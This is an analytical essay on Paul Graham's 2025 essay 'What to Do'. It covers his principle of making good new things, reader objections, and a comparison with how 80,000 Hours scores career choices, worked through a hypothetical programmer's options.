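# Paul Graham's "What to Do": a rule for choosing life work

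## What the essay says and how it argues

*What to Do* is a short essay that the programmer, writer and investor Paul Graham published on his website in March 2025. Graham asks what a person should do with their life, and answers with three principles: help people, take care of the world, and make good new things. He regards the first two as obvious. Most of the essay is about the third, and why older moral teachers said so little about it.

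Graham earned a doctorate in computer science at Harvard and then studied painting in Rhode Island and Florence, according to Faster Than Normal's profile *Paul Graham*. In 1995 he and the computer scientist Robert Morris wrote Viaweb, which the Chinese profile *Paul Graham是谁?* ("Who Is Paul Graham?") calls the first web-based application. Yahoo bought it in 1998, and in 2005 Graham helped to found Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups. *Everything Paul Graham Wrote* (zguo0525, 2026), a blogger's summary of all 231 of his essays, names Airbnb, Stripe, Dropbox and Reddit among the companies Y Combinator backed. Technologists read Graham partly because of this record and partly for the writing. Coding Horror's *Paul Graham's Participatory Narcissism*, by a programmer, complains of his self-absorption but still counts most of his essays among the best work on software engineering.

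Much of Graham's earlier advice was about how to make new things. The post *How to Make New Things* passes on one of his recipes: find simple solutions to overlooked problems, release a crude first version, and improve it quickly. In *How to Do Great Work*, Graham (2023) told readers to choose work that suits their aptitude, interests them deeply and leaves room for greatness, but warned that he was assuming a very ambitious reader. In the 2025 essay he asks whether people should make new things at all, a question he had skipped by making that assumption.

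### The case for the third principle

Graham describes his question as one that children ask before they learn not to ask big questions. In the opening, which the blogger lennxa reproduces in *What To Do*, he defends helping people and taking care of the world in a single sentence: "Those two are obvious." He then asks whether there is anything else, and says the answer that comes to mind is "make good new things."

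Graham argues briefly that thinking is the most impressive thing humans can do, and possibly the most impressive thing that can be done at all. He first calls making good new things the best kind of thinking, then immediately corrects this to "the best proof that one has thought well". Marcellus, an Indian investment manager, includes this central passage in its long extracts from the essay.

Graham chose the word "things" carefully. An earlier version of the principle was to have good new ideas, which suits Newton's physics but fits art and music badly. A painting may embody an idea, but it also embodies more than that, unless "idea" covers everything that passes through the nervous system. The wider word is also consistent with his earlier writing. In *Hackers & Painters*, he had already written that programmers and painters are among the most alike of the people he has known, and that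 what they share is making things.

Graham also chose this wording because it favours making things over criticism, which he expects clever readers to drift towards. He grants that critical remarks about other people's work are ideas too, and sometimes valuable, but he thinks people easily overrate them. Criticism seems sophisticated, while making something new often looks awkward, especially at the start, yet he thinks those first steps are the rarest and most valuable.

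Newness matters to Graham because copies do not impress people as originals do. In science, copying is plagiarism. A copy of a great painting is not great art, and someone who keeps making the same thing, however well, is only copying himself. The blogger persdre, in *What to Do*, reads the passage the same way, saying that repeating even one's own work falls short of real innovation. Graham is again judging work by how impressive it is, which is a narrow standard. A builder's tenth sound bridge to the same design does not satisfy the third principle, although it may greatly help the people who cross it.

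Graham gets from what is impressive to what one should do by separating two meanings of "should". The first two principles state duties, while the third describes "how to live to one's full potential". On this reading, a person who never makes anything new has wronged nobody but has left a capacity unused. Much of the argument depends on this distinction, because it is much less odd to say that people live up to their potential by doing the most impressive thing open to them than to infer a duty from the fact that something is impressive.

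It also explains why Graham ends so permissively. He expects many people to devote themselves entirely to taking care of others and a few to mostly make new things, as long as those things do no net harm. He does not say how much of a life should go to each principle.

### Why Cicero and Confucius left it out

Graham then objects to his own answer. He says that a question as basic as what one should do ought to have a fairly stable answer, and that for most of history it did. Both Cicero and Confucius would have told people to be wise, brave, honest, temperate and just, to uphold tradition, and to serve the public interest. For a long time the answer in some places became "Serve God", but in practice people still admired the same conduct, and most Victorians would have accepted the list. The list includes neither making new things nor caring for the world, which Graham finds "a bit worrying".

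Graham is little troubled that the traditional answers omit care for the world, since he thinks people began to worry about the world only when they saw that they could ruin it. He explains the missing third principle at greater length. He argues that the traditional answers told people how to be rather than what to do. Until recent centuries, the audience for such advice was the landowning class, which was also the political class, and its members had little choice of work. They managed their estates, took part in politics and fought when they had to, rather than choosing between physics and writing novels. Other work was acceptable in a man's spare time, though ideally he had no spare time. Graham's evidence is *De Officiis*, Cicero's treatise on duties and one of the great classical answers. Cicero treats writing it as a substitute for his real occupation, saying that he would not be writing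 the book if political upheavals had not shut him out of public life.

Graham uses Archimedes, the Greek mathematician of the third century BC, as a test case. Archimedes proved that a sphere has two thirds of the volume of the smallest cylinder that encloses it. In modern notation, a sphere of radius r has volume (4/3)πr³, and the cylinder, with the same radius and a height of 2r, has volume 2πr³. Course notes from UC Riverside describe this as the work Archimedes liked best, and Graham also mentions how pleased he was with it. Graham says that ancient writers did not urge their readers to emulate Archimedes, because they saw him more as a prodigy than a model. They also did not think of makers as a group, because the people who made new things "ran at right angles to the social hierarchy". Graham argues that Archimedes has become a model now that far more people can choose their work.

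The historical record mostly supports Graham. Heath observes in *Archimedes* that people have traditionally remembered Archimedes almost exclusively for his ingenious mechanical devices, and few people in antiquity knew his mathematical writings. Cicero's description of his visit to Archimedes' tomb, which had a sphere and a cylinder on it, shows that he could admire a maker without advising anyone to become one.

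Graham is less convincing on religion. He mentions Christians who taught that people have a duty to make the most of their God-given gifts, and he suspects they used this as an excuse to study mathematics instead of praying or doing works of charity. But the idea has a basis in scripture. In Matthew's parable of the talents, a master condemns a servant for burying the money entrusted to him. Graham could have cited the parable as a precedent for at least the part of his third principle about using one's potential.

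Even if the historical account is entirely right, it only removes an objection. It explains why Cicero would not have recommended making new things, but it doesn't show whether he should have.

### Objections from Hacker News

The essay drew a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum owned by Y Combinator. The forum's software is written in Arc, a programming language Willison credits to Graham. Some users flagged the essay as unsuitable for the site, but it later returned to view. The commenters were self-selected, and many already had a firm opinion of Graham. As of early April 2025, much of the thread was about his politics or his firm. The thread is useful for finding objections to the essay, but it cannot show how many readers share them.

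Several commenters argued that care for the world is far older than Graham allows. They said that Genesis gives humans stewardship over the earth, that Romans venerated gods of particular places, that farmers have always had to look after their fields, and that such care is central to many aboriginal cultures. The best reply in the thread was that "the world" used to mean the land outside one's door, and that people have thought of the planet as a single thing to look after only since about the time of the space race. That supports a narrower version of Graham's claim. But the objection still has some force, because a farmer's duty to his soil is advice about what to do, and it was addressed to people who were not great landowners. The old answers were therefore less purely about character than Graham claims.

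Others preferred the traditional virtues as a guide. One commenter argued that wisdom, courage and honesty have proved their worth over time in many cultures, whereas "taking care of the world" has not. Another added that people can control their own virtues, while Robespierre, Lenin, Mao and Pol Pot all set out to take care of the world. A commenter replied that a value's survival shows how well it spreads, not how good it is. Upholding tradition, for instance, reproduces whatever social order teaches it, and a person who followed the whole list of virtues in a slave-owning society would probably not have worked to end slavery. The list was also less universal than both sides assumed, since Lao Tse would have disagreed with Confucius, and the Greek philosophers disagreed with one another.

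Graham's own distinction seems the stronger reply, however. A wise, brave and honest person still has to choose between nursing, physics and writing novels, and those virtues don't determine the choice. They do add something the three principles lack, since Graham says very little about how to behave while doing the work, and a reader can follow the principles without giving up the virtues.

A more philosophical commenter challenged the premise about thinking, using Aristotle's division between *theoria* (knowing for the sake of truth), *praxis* (acting for its own sake), and *poiesis* (producing something separate from the act). The commenter argued that the best kind of thinking is different from the best proof of having thought well, just as the knowledge that matters is different from the exam result that proves it. If thinking is the height of human ability, then *theoria* should come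 first and making things should support it.

We can infer Graham's answer from an older essay. According to persdre's summary in *How to Do Philosophy*, Graham thinks that Aristotle went wrong by prizing theoretical knowledge for its uselessness, and that outside mathematics words fail when people push them too far. If so, thought that never has to produce anything can easily go wrong without the thinker noticing, so proof of having thought well is worth nearly as much as the thinking. This is a reasonable defence of making things as a discipline, but it does not show that making is better than knowing, or give someone who already ranks contemplation highest a reason to change their mind.

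Another reader thought that what people can build only together is more impressive than anything one person thinks up. Graham can accept this with little change to his argument. A jet engine is a new thing even if it took thousands of people to make it work, and the third principle doesn't require the maker to work alone, although his examples are all famous individuals.

The deepest objection is that the third principle, making good new things, is only a means to the other two. One commenter supposed that Graham, if asked which good new thing to make, would have to answer with his own motto, "Make something people want". It is hard to see how a thing could be good if nobody wants it and it does not improve the world. But Archimedes' theorem seems to have been a good new thing when he proved it, before anyone had a use for it. If making were only a means, the proof would have had no value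 until someone applied it. A song is a weaker counterexample, since pleasing listeners is already a way to help people.

Graham weakens this defence in his last paragraph by reassuring the reader that people who make something amazing usually help others, whether they mean to or not. His example is Newton, who worked from curiosity and ambition and whose physics has had enormous practical effects. But if making things is worthwhile in itself, Graham should not need this reassurance. The evidence for it is also thin. Graham calls Newton's case the rule rather than the exception, yet people whose original work came to nothing rarely become well-known examples, and one commenter thought the odds of producing anything like the jet engine or the microprocessor were low. The third principle is distinct from the first two only if some things are good regardless of their use. Graham appears to believe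 this but does not argue for it.

Many commenters found the essay trite. One wrote that nobody gets up in the morning intending to make old, bad things. gleech, writing about a different essay, defended Graham's work as often seeming shallow and unsupported on first reading but having a great model of the world in it. Graham also holds that philosophers should look for the most general of the useful things they can say, and such statements are bound to sound plain. He writes in *The Age of the Essay* that writing should convince because the writer got the right answers, not because the writer argued well, which may be why Graham defends his claims so lightly here.

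The thread contains better evidence that the principle has some content, because commenters disagreed with it, and people don't bother to deny truisms. One commenter said that there are too many things already, and that the most pressing problems have known solutions that politics blocks. Another would rather maintain and improve what works. They disputed the importance of newness and of making things. The charge of triteness does hold for the word "good", since Graham leaves makers to decide what kinds of new things count, so a reader can accept the third principle in full and still not know which of two new projects is better.

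## Using the rule to choose work

Graham's 2025 essay *What to Do* contains instructions that a reader can put in order, though he does not present the essay as a procedure. The reader first decides how to divide a working life between care and making things, and then looks for work that other people undervalue. The reader then checks that the result will not do more harm than good to people or the world, and finally favors things that help. In 2023, Graham told ambitious young people who did not know what to work on that "there is no systematic procedure you can follow", because the biographies he had read were full of luck. People found their life's work through a chance meeting or a book they happened to pick up. His earlier essays fill in much of the missing detail, though some of their advice conflicts with *What to Do*.

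### Deciding the mix

Graham's forecast that many people will only care for others and a few will mostly make things gives little help to someone deciding which group to join. *How to Do Great Work* contains a hint. Graham advises readers to avoid people who drain their energy, but adds that if there is someone they need to take care of, "that takes precedence". The remark is about private life rather than careers, but it fits his view that care is a duty and making new things is a way to use one's full potential. A duty would normally come first. This suggests that someone with a sick parent and a novel to write would put the parent first, at least for this year, but it doesn't help someone with no pressing duties choose between nursing and physics.

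Several commenters in the Hacker News thread thought Graham had overlooked most working people. They meant people who do maintenance work, which keeps existing things and people in good order. One listed nurses, electricians, emergency dispatchers, firefighters and mechanics, and pointed out that everyone's electricity and running water depend on such work.

Nurses and firefighters help people, so Graham would say that they are doing what they should. But his claim that people live up to their full potential by making good new things implies that a nurse who gives excellent care for forty years has fallen short of hers. Graham doesn't argue for that conclusion, and it is hard to believe, because good nursing takes a great deal of thought even though it leaves no new object behind as proof.

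The line between maintaining and making is also blurry. Another commenter asked whether someone who takes a program from version 1.2.1 to 1.4.7 is building or maintaining, and what to call the person who makes it run faster. The first commenter answered that restoring a thing to an earlier state is maintenance, while improving on its previous best is building. The other objected that good maintenance stops things from failing, so there may be nothing to restore. The proposed line is still useful to someone choosing a job, because they can ask how much of the work would improve on what already exists, rather than going by the job title.

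Graham's earlier advice accommodates this kind of work better than the 2025 essay does. In 2023 he wrote that great work often shows the latent potential of something that already exists, and he gave James Watt as an example. Watt developed his improved steam engine after he repaired a model of Thomas Newcomen's and noticed how much steam it wasted. One commenter made a similar case for maintenance, arguing that people have to understand a thing to maintain it, and that a thing others have maintained for years is probably valuable. A maintenance job may therefore be a good place to look for something new to make, if the employer leaves time for it.

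### Finding candidates

Graham sets no threshold for which new things count because people often despise new kinds of work at first, as he explains in the passage lennxa reproduces. For example, Raymond Chandler wrote detective stories for pulp magazines, which published cheap popular fiction, and Graham ranks him among the best writers of the twentieth century. Graham thinks this pattern is common enough to use as a recipe. If a person is excited about a kind of work that lacks prestige, and can explain what everyone else is overlooking about it, that work is one "to seek out".

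In 2023, Graham had already given a reason to distrust prestige, calling it "at best a trailing indicator" of the value of a type of work. He advised asking instead how well the work could be done. Chandler's view of pulp fiction fits this advice. According to one commenter, he found the genre formulaic and saw editors punish attempts to escape the formula, but thought a writer who never tried was a hopeless hack. He saw that the form allowed much better writing than the magazines required.

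But we know about Chandler because he succeeded. Many other people wrote for the pulps, some presumably with as much excitement and as little prestige, and almost nobody reads them now. Most work that lacks prestige will not turn out to be great, and Graham says something similar about ideas: "Often ideas that seem bad are bad." The second half of the test therefore matters far more than the first. In a note to the 2023 essay, he warns that someone who can't explain the neglect any better than "they don't get it" is starting to resemble a crank. The test in that essay was also stricter, because it required enough expertise to say precisely what others were overlooking, whereas the 2025 version requires only an explanation. A confident beginner can nearly always explain why everyone else is wrong, so anyone using the test to choose work should keep the older requirement.

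Expertise takes time, and most of *How to Do Great Work* is about acquiring it. The essay's four steps are to choose a field, learn enough to reach one of the frontiers of knowledge, notice the gaps there, and explore the promising ones. Graham thinks people discover their aptitudes and interests mainly by working, so for the first step he tells them to guess, start, and switch if something more exciting turns up. Choosing a field this way is slow, and Graham concedes that in the worst case a person chooses late and still knows very little about the alternatives. A teacher who turned the essay into an hour of exercises begins by asking students how many areas they have seriously tried.

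The prestige test comes too early for most young people. A newcomer may notice something odd that the experts have stopped seeing, but Graham puts the chance that the newcomer is wrong at 99%. He advises newcomers to remember the oddity, keep learning, and come back to it later.

In 2008, Graham published a more practical recipe for people who have found a gap. It is to find a simple solution to an overlooked problem that actually needs solving, deliver it as informally as possible, start with a crude version and improve it quickly. SKMurphy's blog post *Paul Graham's Six Principles for Making New Things* lists these principles and compares them with a maxim of the computing pioneer Bob Bemer, "Do Something Small But Useful Now".

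In the passage quoted in *How to Make New Things*, Graham notes that this strategy is very likely to draw contempt. Simple solutions look less impressive than complex ones, and overlooked problems are by definition ones that most people think don't matter. When work is delivered informally, people have to understand it instead of judging its presentation, and a crude first version is small and incomplete. Graham compares the strategy to contrarian investing, where a good investment is supposed to look wrong to the average person. The maker has less competition, saves the effort of looking impressive, and is less likely to fool himself along with his audience.

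A maker who expects contempt can mistake it for encouragement. Bad projects are met with contempt too, so it is weak evidence of a project's worth. The recipe's requirement that the problem actually needs solving protects against this mistake, but the prestige test of 2025 leaves that requirement out. Graham advises makers to meet it by making something they want themselves, showing it to people early, and changing it according to the response. Whether a few strangers keep using the crude version is much better evidence than onlookers' opinions. It is also better evidence than the maker's enthusiasm, particularly since Graham allows people to exaggerate the importance of their work to themselves if that helps them discover something.

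### Ruling out net harm

Graham says that makers should at least ensure their new things don't do net harm, but he doesn't say how. He also trusts the sort of people who make good new things to stay honest without rules. One commenter answered that people have done horrible things in the name of progress, including shipping slaves to another continent. Graham's claim is also close to circular, because he can always reply that someone who made a harmful thing was not that sort of person. It doesn't help people judge beforehand whether their own project is harmful.

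Other commenters doubted that anyone could know. They asked whether the internet or social media had done more good than harm, and one quoted the French theorist Paul Virilio, "When you invent the ship, you also invent the shipwreck." Another replied that hardly anyone will build a platform for billions of people, and that smaller cases are often easy to judge. This commenter gave the example of an app that tracks ovulation and passes the data to companies so that they can fire pregnant workers before they owe them leave. Someone else mentioned a gambling app that detects when users are struggling to quit and sends them promotions.

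I think that reply is right about most projects, but adding up harms and benefits has little to do with why these cases are easy. The ovulation app might be useful to a million women and lead to a few hundred losing their jobs, and on some ways of counting it would do no net harm. People condemn it anyway, because it betrays its own users. One commenter's checklist for makers includes the question of whether a thing helps some people while actively harming others. Graham's condition leaves that question out, since a large enough benefit to one group can cancel any harm to another, so someone applying his rule would do well to ask it separately.

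The rule is hardest to apply to things that look good when people make them. One commenter brought up Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who developed leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Lead stopped engines from knocking, and CFCs replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. But lead from exhaust poisoned people around the world, and CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Only leaded petrol was a failure to check, because doctors had long known that lead was a poison, and public health experts warned against adding it to petrol in the 1920s. Nobody worked out the danger of CFCs to the ozone layer until the 1970s, some four decades after Midgley's work. A careful inventor could have rejected leaded petrol and still have gone ahead with CFCs in good conscience. So Graham asks too much when he tells makers to "make sure". They can find out what people already know about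 the risks, and take it seriously even when it is inconvenient.

The 2008 recipe helps a little here. A crude first version reaches few people, and rapid improvement gives its maker a chance to repair the damage. This works when the people harmed are users who notice quickly and complain. It would not have prevented the harm from CFCs, which built up slowly and affected everyone. Some of Graham's other advice makes the check harder. In 2023 he told people building powerful tools to make them "gratuitously unrestrictive", because users will find uses the builder did not expect. He was thinking of good uses, but a builder who accepts the no-net-harm condition also has to consider bad ones, and may want to keep some restrictions.

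### Preferring things that help

Graham's last step, trying to help people or the world with what you make, is optional. In the closing passage that Marcellus quotes, Graham suggests that makers who do this may be "ahead on the trade". They will have less freedom in what they make, but more energy for making it.

Graham gives no evidence for this, and the thread offers only anecdotes. One commenter had spent years writing free software for organizations that help people, without pay or awards and often with curt replies from those he helped. He called it a labour of love and planned to continue, but he also enjoyed the craft, so the wish to help may not have been what kept him going. Another had spent much of a career trying to build things that seemed amazing, and learned through many disappointments that helping people means starting from what they need now. People who want to help don't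 necessarily know what to build, and Graham's advice to make what you want yourself is safest when the maker has the same problem as the users.

Graham then seems to retract this whole step. Using Newton as his example, he concludes that people who think they can make something amazing "should probably just go ahead and do it". This is better read as dropping only the preference for things that help, although on its own it would also exempt the people most likely to change the world from the no-net-harm condition. Newton's work had benefits he did not intend, which is a reason not to insist that makers aim at benefits, but not a reason to ignore a harm they can already see.

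On that reading the advice is consistent but still too relaxed. If amazing things have large effects that their makers did not intend, some of those effects will be bad. Midgley could fairly have called his refrigerants amazing. The more powerful a new thing is, the more its maker should worry about the condition, yet Graham's encouragement is strongest in those cases.

The advice also depends on people judging their own chances, and few makers produce anything like Newton's physics. In 2023 Graham wrote that ability, interest, effort and luck are factors in great work "in the literal, mathematical sense". That is,

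great work = ability × interest × effort × luck,

so a value near zero for any one of them brings the result close to zero. He then set luck aside because nobody can do anything about it. That is sensible for someone who has already decided to try. But someone who is still choosing can do something about luck, by choosing work that needs less of it. A competent nurse will almost certainly help people, while a competent physicist may spend a career on an idea that turns out to be wrong. Graham's answer is to take as much risk as one can afford, and he adds that even failed projects can teach something. How much a person can afford depends largely on money, as one commenter implied with the sarcastic advice that people should choose wealthier parents.

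### A programmer's three options

A hypothetical programmer could maintain the record system that a hospital's doctors use to look up patients' drugs and allergies. She could join a startup that makes a budgeting app, when dozens already exist. Or she could build a tool that nobody else is making, which would filter out accidental clicks so that people with hand tremors can fill in online forms. Her father has a tremor, and she has watched him give up on his bank's website.

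Deciding the mix does not rule out any of the three. The hospital job clearly helps people, and Graham would accept it as a whole career. One sympathetic commenter read the essay as more demanding, and said that a person with several job offers should choose building something new over managing an old product, which would count against the hospital. But Graham treats making new things as a way to live up to one's potential, not as a duty, so the programmer would do nothing wrong by taking the hospital job.

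The prestige test is more useful for comparing the startup with the tremor tool. Budgeting apps are popular to build, and she can't name anything the existing companies have missed. Graham warned in 2023 against chasing something just because others are. Even in a crowded field, the startup would look better if she had noticed an overlooked problem, for example that all the apps are designed for a monthly salary and fail people with irregular pay.

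With the tremor tool, she can say exactly what others overlook. Designers test their forms with steady hands, and people with tremors leave the site without complaining, so the companies never find out why. But she doesn't yet know whether the problem needs solving. Perhaps nobody makes such a tool because most people with tremors already do their banking by phone. She could learn a lot by giving a crude version to her father and ten other people for a month.

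She has to be careful about how crude the tool is, because it would have access to everything its users type, including bank passwords, and a leak could hurt the people she wants to help. The no-net-harm condition therefore limits the advice to release early, and she should begin with practice forms that contain no real data. The budgeting app may pass or fail depending on how the company makes money, so she should ask before joining whether it sells customers' spending records. At the hospital she would mainly need to avoid breaking things, since an update that hid an allergy could kill a patient.

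Graham's rule favours the tremor tool, if the trial goes well. It is new and helps people, and because of her father she would probably work on it with more energy than on a budgeting app. But the rule does not settle whether a fairly certain benefit to one hospital's patients matters more than a possible benefit to many more people with tremors. It also does not account for who would run the record system if she turned the job down. She could estimate these things numerically, but Graham does not provide any numbers.

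She still needs to pay her rent, and Graham says in a note to the 2023 essay that people can rarely get paid for doing exactly what they want, especially early on. They can take paid work close to it and try to push it closer, which compromises the work, or get paid for something else and struggle to find time for their own projects. She could maintain the hospital's records by day and build the tool in the evenings. That would let her test the idea without giving up her salary, but she would make slower progress and have to save enough energy for a day job in which mistakes are dangerous.

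## How effective altruists choose careers, and where the methods disagree

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to benefit others as much as possible, and acts on the result. Its main career adviser is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the length of a typical career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*, a founder describes the Oxford seminar that prompted the project. The ethicist Toby Ord reviewed hundreds of studies on the cost of saving a life in different countries. The cheapest methods, such as childhood vaccination, cost hundreds of times less than others. The founder inferred that ten years at one of the most effective organisations could achieve as much as 1,000 years at a typical one.

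Because the differences between careers are so large, 80,000 Hours tells people to compare them before committing to one. It thinks "follow your passion" is backwards, because passion comes from getting good at something that helps others. Graham starts with what excites the person. Although 80,000 Hours went through Y Combinator in 2015, he and effective altruists do not seem to have debated his essay, so a comparison rests on what each has written separately.

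### The procedure

The first step is to choose a problem. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* recommends comparing problems on three factors. Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how few people already work on it and how little money it receives, relative to its size. Solvability is how much progress extra work would bring. 80,000 Hours wants rough numbers for all three because people judge size badly by intuition. In one study, people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000.

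The three factors multiply, which is easiest to see in the standard form of the framework:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra person)

The first bracket is scale, the second solvability and the third neglectedness. Adding one person increases a field of ten people by 10%, but a field of 1,000 by only 0.1%. 80,000 Hours thinks progress on a problem probably grows with the logarithm of the resources R spent on it, so an extra unit of effort adds progress proportional to 1/R. If two problems are equally large and one already gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is about ten times harder. The pattern can reverse when fewer than 100 people work on an issue, because the first few may make each other more productive.

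A popular programme can still fail on solvability. The American scheme Scared Straight tried to frighten young offenders out of crime by showing them what jail was like, but it probably made them commit more crimes. Still, 80,000 Hours does not limit people to proven methods, a limit that would exclude most research and political campaigning. It also accepts what it calls a hits-based approach, meaning work with a small but realistic chance of a very large effect.

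The next step is to ask how much a role would let someone contribute to the problem. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* covers research, government, spreading ideas, building organisations, and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid, harmless job to donate. Jeff, a software engineer at Google, is an example of earning to give. By approximate 2012 figures, he could donate half of a $250,000 salary, enough to pay two nonprofit heads, and still live on about twice what either of them earned. Ten years later he joined a project that detects new pandemics, because it needed skilled people more than money.

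A role's contribution also depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if you do the work and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a hypothetical bystander who pushes paramedics aside and performs CPR. The patient survives with a damaged spine but would have recovered fully in the paramedics' care, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is an injury, even though the CPR directly saved a life. Similarly, Donald Henderson often gets the credit for eradicating smallpox, but he took over an existing programme that would probably have succeeded without him. Viktor Zhdanov, a little-known Soviet official, had persuaded the World Health Organization to start it.

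The last factor is personal fit, or how well someone is likely to do in a particular kind of work. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* multiplies the impact of a role by personal fit, because output varies so much between people. A study of leaders in several fields found that the top 10% made about half of the contributions. 80,000 Hours therefore never recommends a high-impact job that someone would do badly. It also distrusts introspection to discover fit, and suggests a series of tests that starts with a few hours of reading and conversation and ends with a long internship or a degree.

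### Harmful jobs

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against work that directly causes significant harm by default, even where a method that adds up benefits might permit it for the greater good. It accepts that every career does some harm, since even a good doctor will make mistakes. But work that directly causes significant harm may violate people's rights, and it can damage the worker's character and reputation. The benefits are also likely to be smaller than they look, because when an option seems exceptionally good, the estimate is often partly wrong. There is usually a similar, harmless job that is almost as good.

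80,000 Hours allows exceptions in emergencies, and suggests as a rough guide that the benefits should be about 100 times the harms. Below that ratio, it advises people to refuse if they would be harming others as a means to their end, if those harmed have not consented, or if the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. This is stricter than Graham's no-net-harm condition. The ovulation app that passed its users' data to employers would fail this test simply because the users had not consented.

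Effective altruists have learned from experience that they need such a rule. Sam Bankman-Fried, once the best-known person earning to give, built his fortune on fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and received a 25-year prison sentence. 80,000 Hours had featured him on its website and now says it greatly regrets doing so.

### The shift towards AI

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other areas. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. It thought that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that few people were working on the dangers, and that people should try to influence the technology before laws and norms had settled. It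 called the decision a bet that might fail, and still did not think that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

80,000 Hours has since gone further. In July 2026 it removed senior and mid-career roles unrelated to advanced AI from its job board, while slightly widening its criteria for early-career ones. The board now links more prominently to others that list such roles, and in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) 80,000 Hours admits that "we could be wrong". On its home page, *We’ll help you find a role that shapes the future*, it ranks power-seeking AI systems first among the world's problems, ahead of extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, great power conflict and factory farming, and says that readers who want a high-impact career "should urgently consider" working on AI. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) praised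 people who can switch to the issue full time, but acknowledged that most cannot and suggested projects for them. The movement's focus on AI has also drawn criticism. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentions accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour.

The shift follows from multiplying the factors, because the scale of a problem that might threaten everyone's future can outweigh almost anything else. It also makes the advice depend heavily on forecasts. Someone who accepts the method but thinks dangerous AI is unlikely, or that extra people can do little about it, will get a different ranking. The same reasoning makes the abandoned areas more attractive to others, since 80,000 Hours expected its departure to leave them more neglected. It invited people to start new projects there, such as one giving careers advice on biosecurity.

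### Scoring the programmer's options

The programmer who is choosing between a hospital's record system, a budgeting startup and a new tool for people with hand tremors can use part of this procedure. Suppose she measures each option by the hours it saves its users every year. Her score is then

counterfactual hours = chance of success × hours saved if it succeeds × share that would not happen anyway

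All the figures below are invented.

| Option | Chance of success | Hours saved per year if it succeeds | Share that would happen anyway | Counterfactual hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital system | 100% | 20,000 | 80% | 4,000 |
| Accessibility tool | 5% | 200,000 | 10% | 9,000 |
| Crowded startup | 20% | 100,000 | 90% | 2,000 |

The tool ranks first only because of the counterfactual step. If she ignored what would happen without her, the hospital and the startup would tie at 20,000 expected hours and the tool would come last with 10,000. But the hospital would hire another competent programmer if she turned the job down, and people who want a budgeting app already have dozens to choose from.

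The result also depends on her guess at the tool's chance of success, p. The tool's score is p × 180,000, which equals the hospital's 4,000 when p is about 2.2%. Below that, she should take the hospital job. She can't tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance by thinking about it, so she needs a test. Suppose a tool that would succeed has a 90% chance of passing a month's trial, and one that wouldn't has a 30% chance. A pass would raise her estimate from 5% to about 14%, and a failure would lower it to under 1%. If she ran the trial and took the hospital job after a failure, she could expect about 10,800 hours a year, against 9,000 if she committed to the tool at once. She would spend that month the same way whether she followed Graham's advice to release a crude version early or 80,000 Hours' advice to run small tests.

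Hours are a poor unit in some respects. An extra hour a doctor can spend with patients probably matters more than an hour someone saves on a budget, and the table leaves out harms such as a patient dying because the system hid an allergy. She could add weights to account for this, but the weights would be guesses too.

A bigger omission is that the table skips the first step of the procedure, which is to ask which problems are largest. Her three options came from the job market and her own family. 80,000 Hours estimates that the cheapest programmes, such as malaria medicine, can save a life for around $3,000. If the person saved lives another fifty years, they gain about 440,000 hours, nearly fifty times the tool's annual score. On this measure, whether she gives away $3,000 a year matters far more than which of the three jobs she takes. She can do both, but Graham's rule would not have led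 her to compare them.

### Curiosity or problems first

Curiosity alone would sometimes lead a person to one of the largest problems, but not reliably. The founder of 80,000 Hours got interested in climate change at 16 because people were talking about it and it appealed to a "sciency" teenager. Parasitic worms have given a billion people tropical diseases that are much easier to treat than cancer, but hardly anyone in a rich country grows up fascinated by them. Work on lead paint also had little to attract someone looking for an intellectual frontier, since the dangers of lead were already well known. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a nonprofit, took evidence of high lead levels to governments and manufacturers. Malawi began to enforce its existing rules, and by 2024 its paint market was almost free of lead.

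Interest is also a weak guide to ability. 80,000 Hours cites a meta-analysis of a century of research on hiring, which found that the match between a person's interests and a job had a correlation of only 0.24 with performance, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews, the best method. This is evidence against choosing a field because it sounds exciting. It is weaker evidence against Graham's rule, because the interest tests sort people into six broad types, while Graham means an intense curiosity about particular questions.

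Graham's strongest argument is that nobody can rank problems that haven't been discovered yet. Alan Turing is one of 80,000 Hours' examples of a high-impact researcher, and much of his work was on the abstract mathematics of computing, which had no practical use at first. If he had scored his options by scale and neglectedness in the 1930s, he would have had no way to estimate the value of a future computer industry. 80,000 Hours partly accepts this argument, and says that people who might be in the top few percent of any academic field should seriously consider research even if they can't see how it will be useful. Graham draws a similar conclusion from Newton, but his essay addresses far more people.

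80,000 Hours began much as Graham would recommend. Two students became absorbed in a question that careers advisers were ignoring and gave a lecture on it. Five of the 30 or so people there decided to change their plans completely. The students then started work in a basement behind an estate agent's.

Both methods involve looking for work that others have missed. Graham's prestige test picks out exciting work that people look down on, and 80,000 Hours warns that working on a neglected problem may mean "looking a little weird". Both methods also involve explaining why the work is neglected. 80,000 Hours offers some general reasons: people overlook distant victims, unlikely disasters, and groups with little political protection, such as animals and future generations. The two tests can disagree. Many writers were already producing pulp fiction when Raymond Chandler took it up, so the field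 lacked ambition rather than writers. Treating parasitic worms is neglected, but someone who delivers the standard pills makes nothing new. Neglectedness is the better test for finding people who need help, though the prestige test is better for finding work that could be done to a higher standard.

### A condition or a maximum

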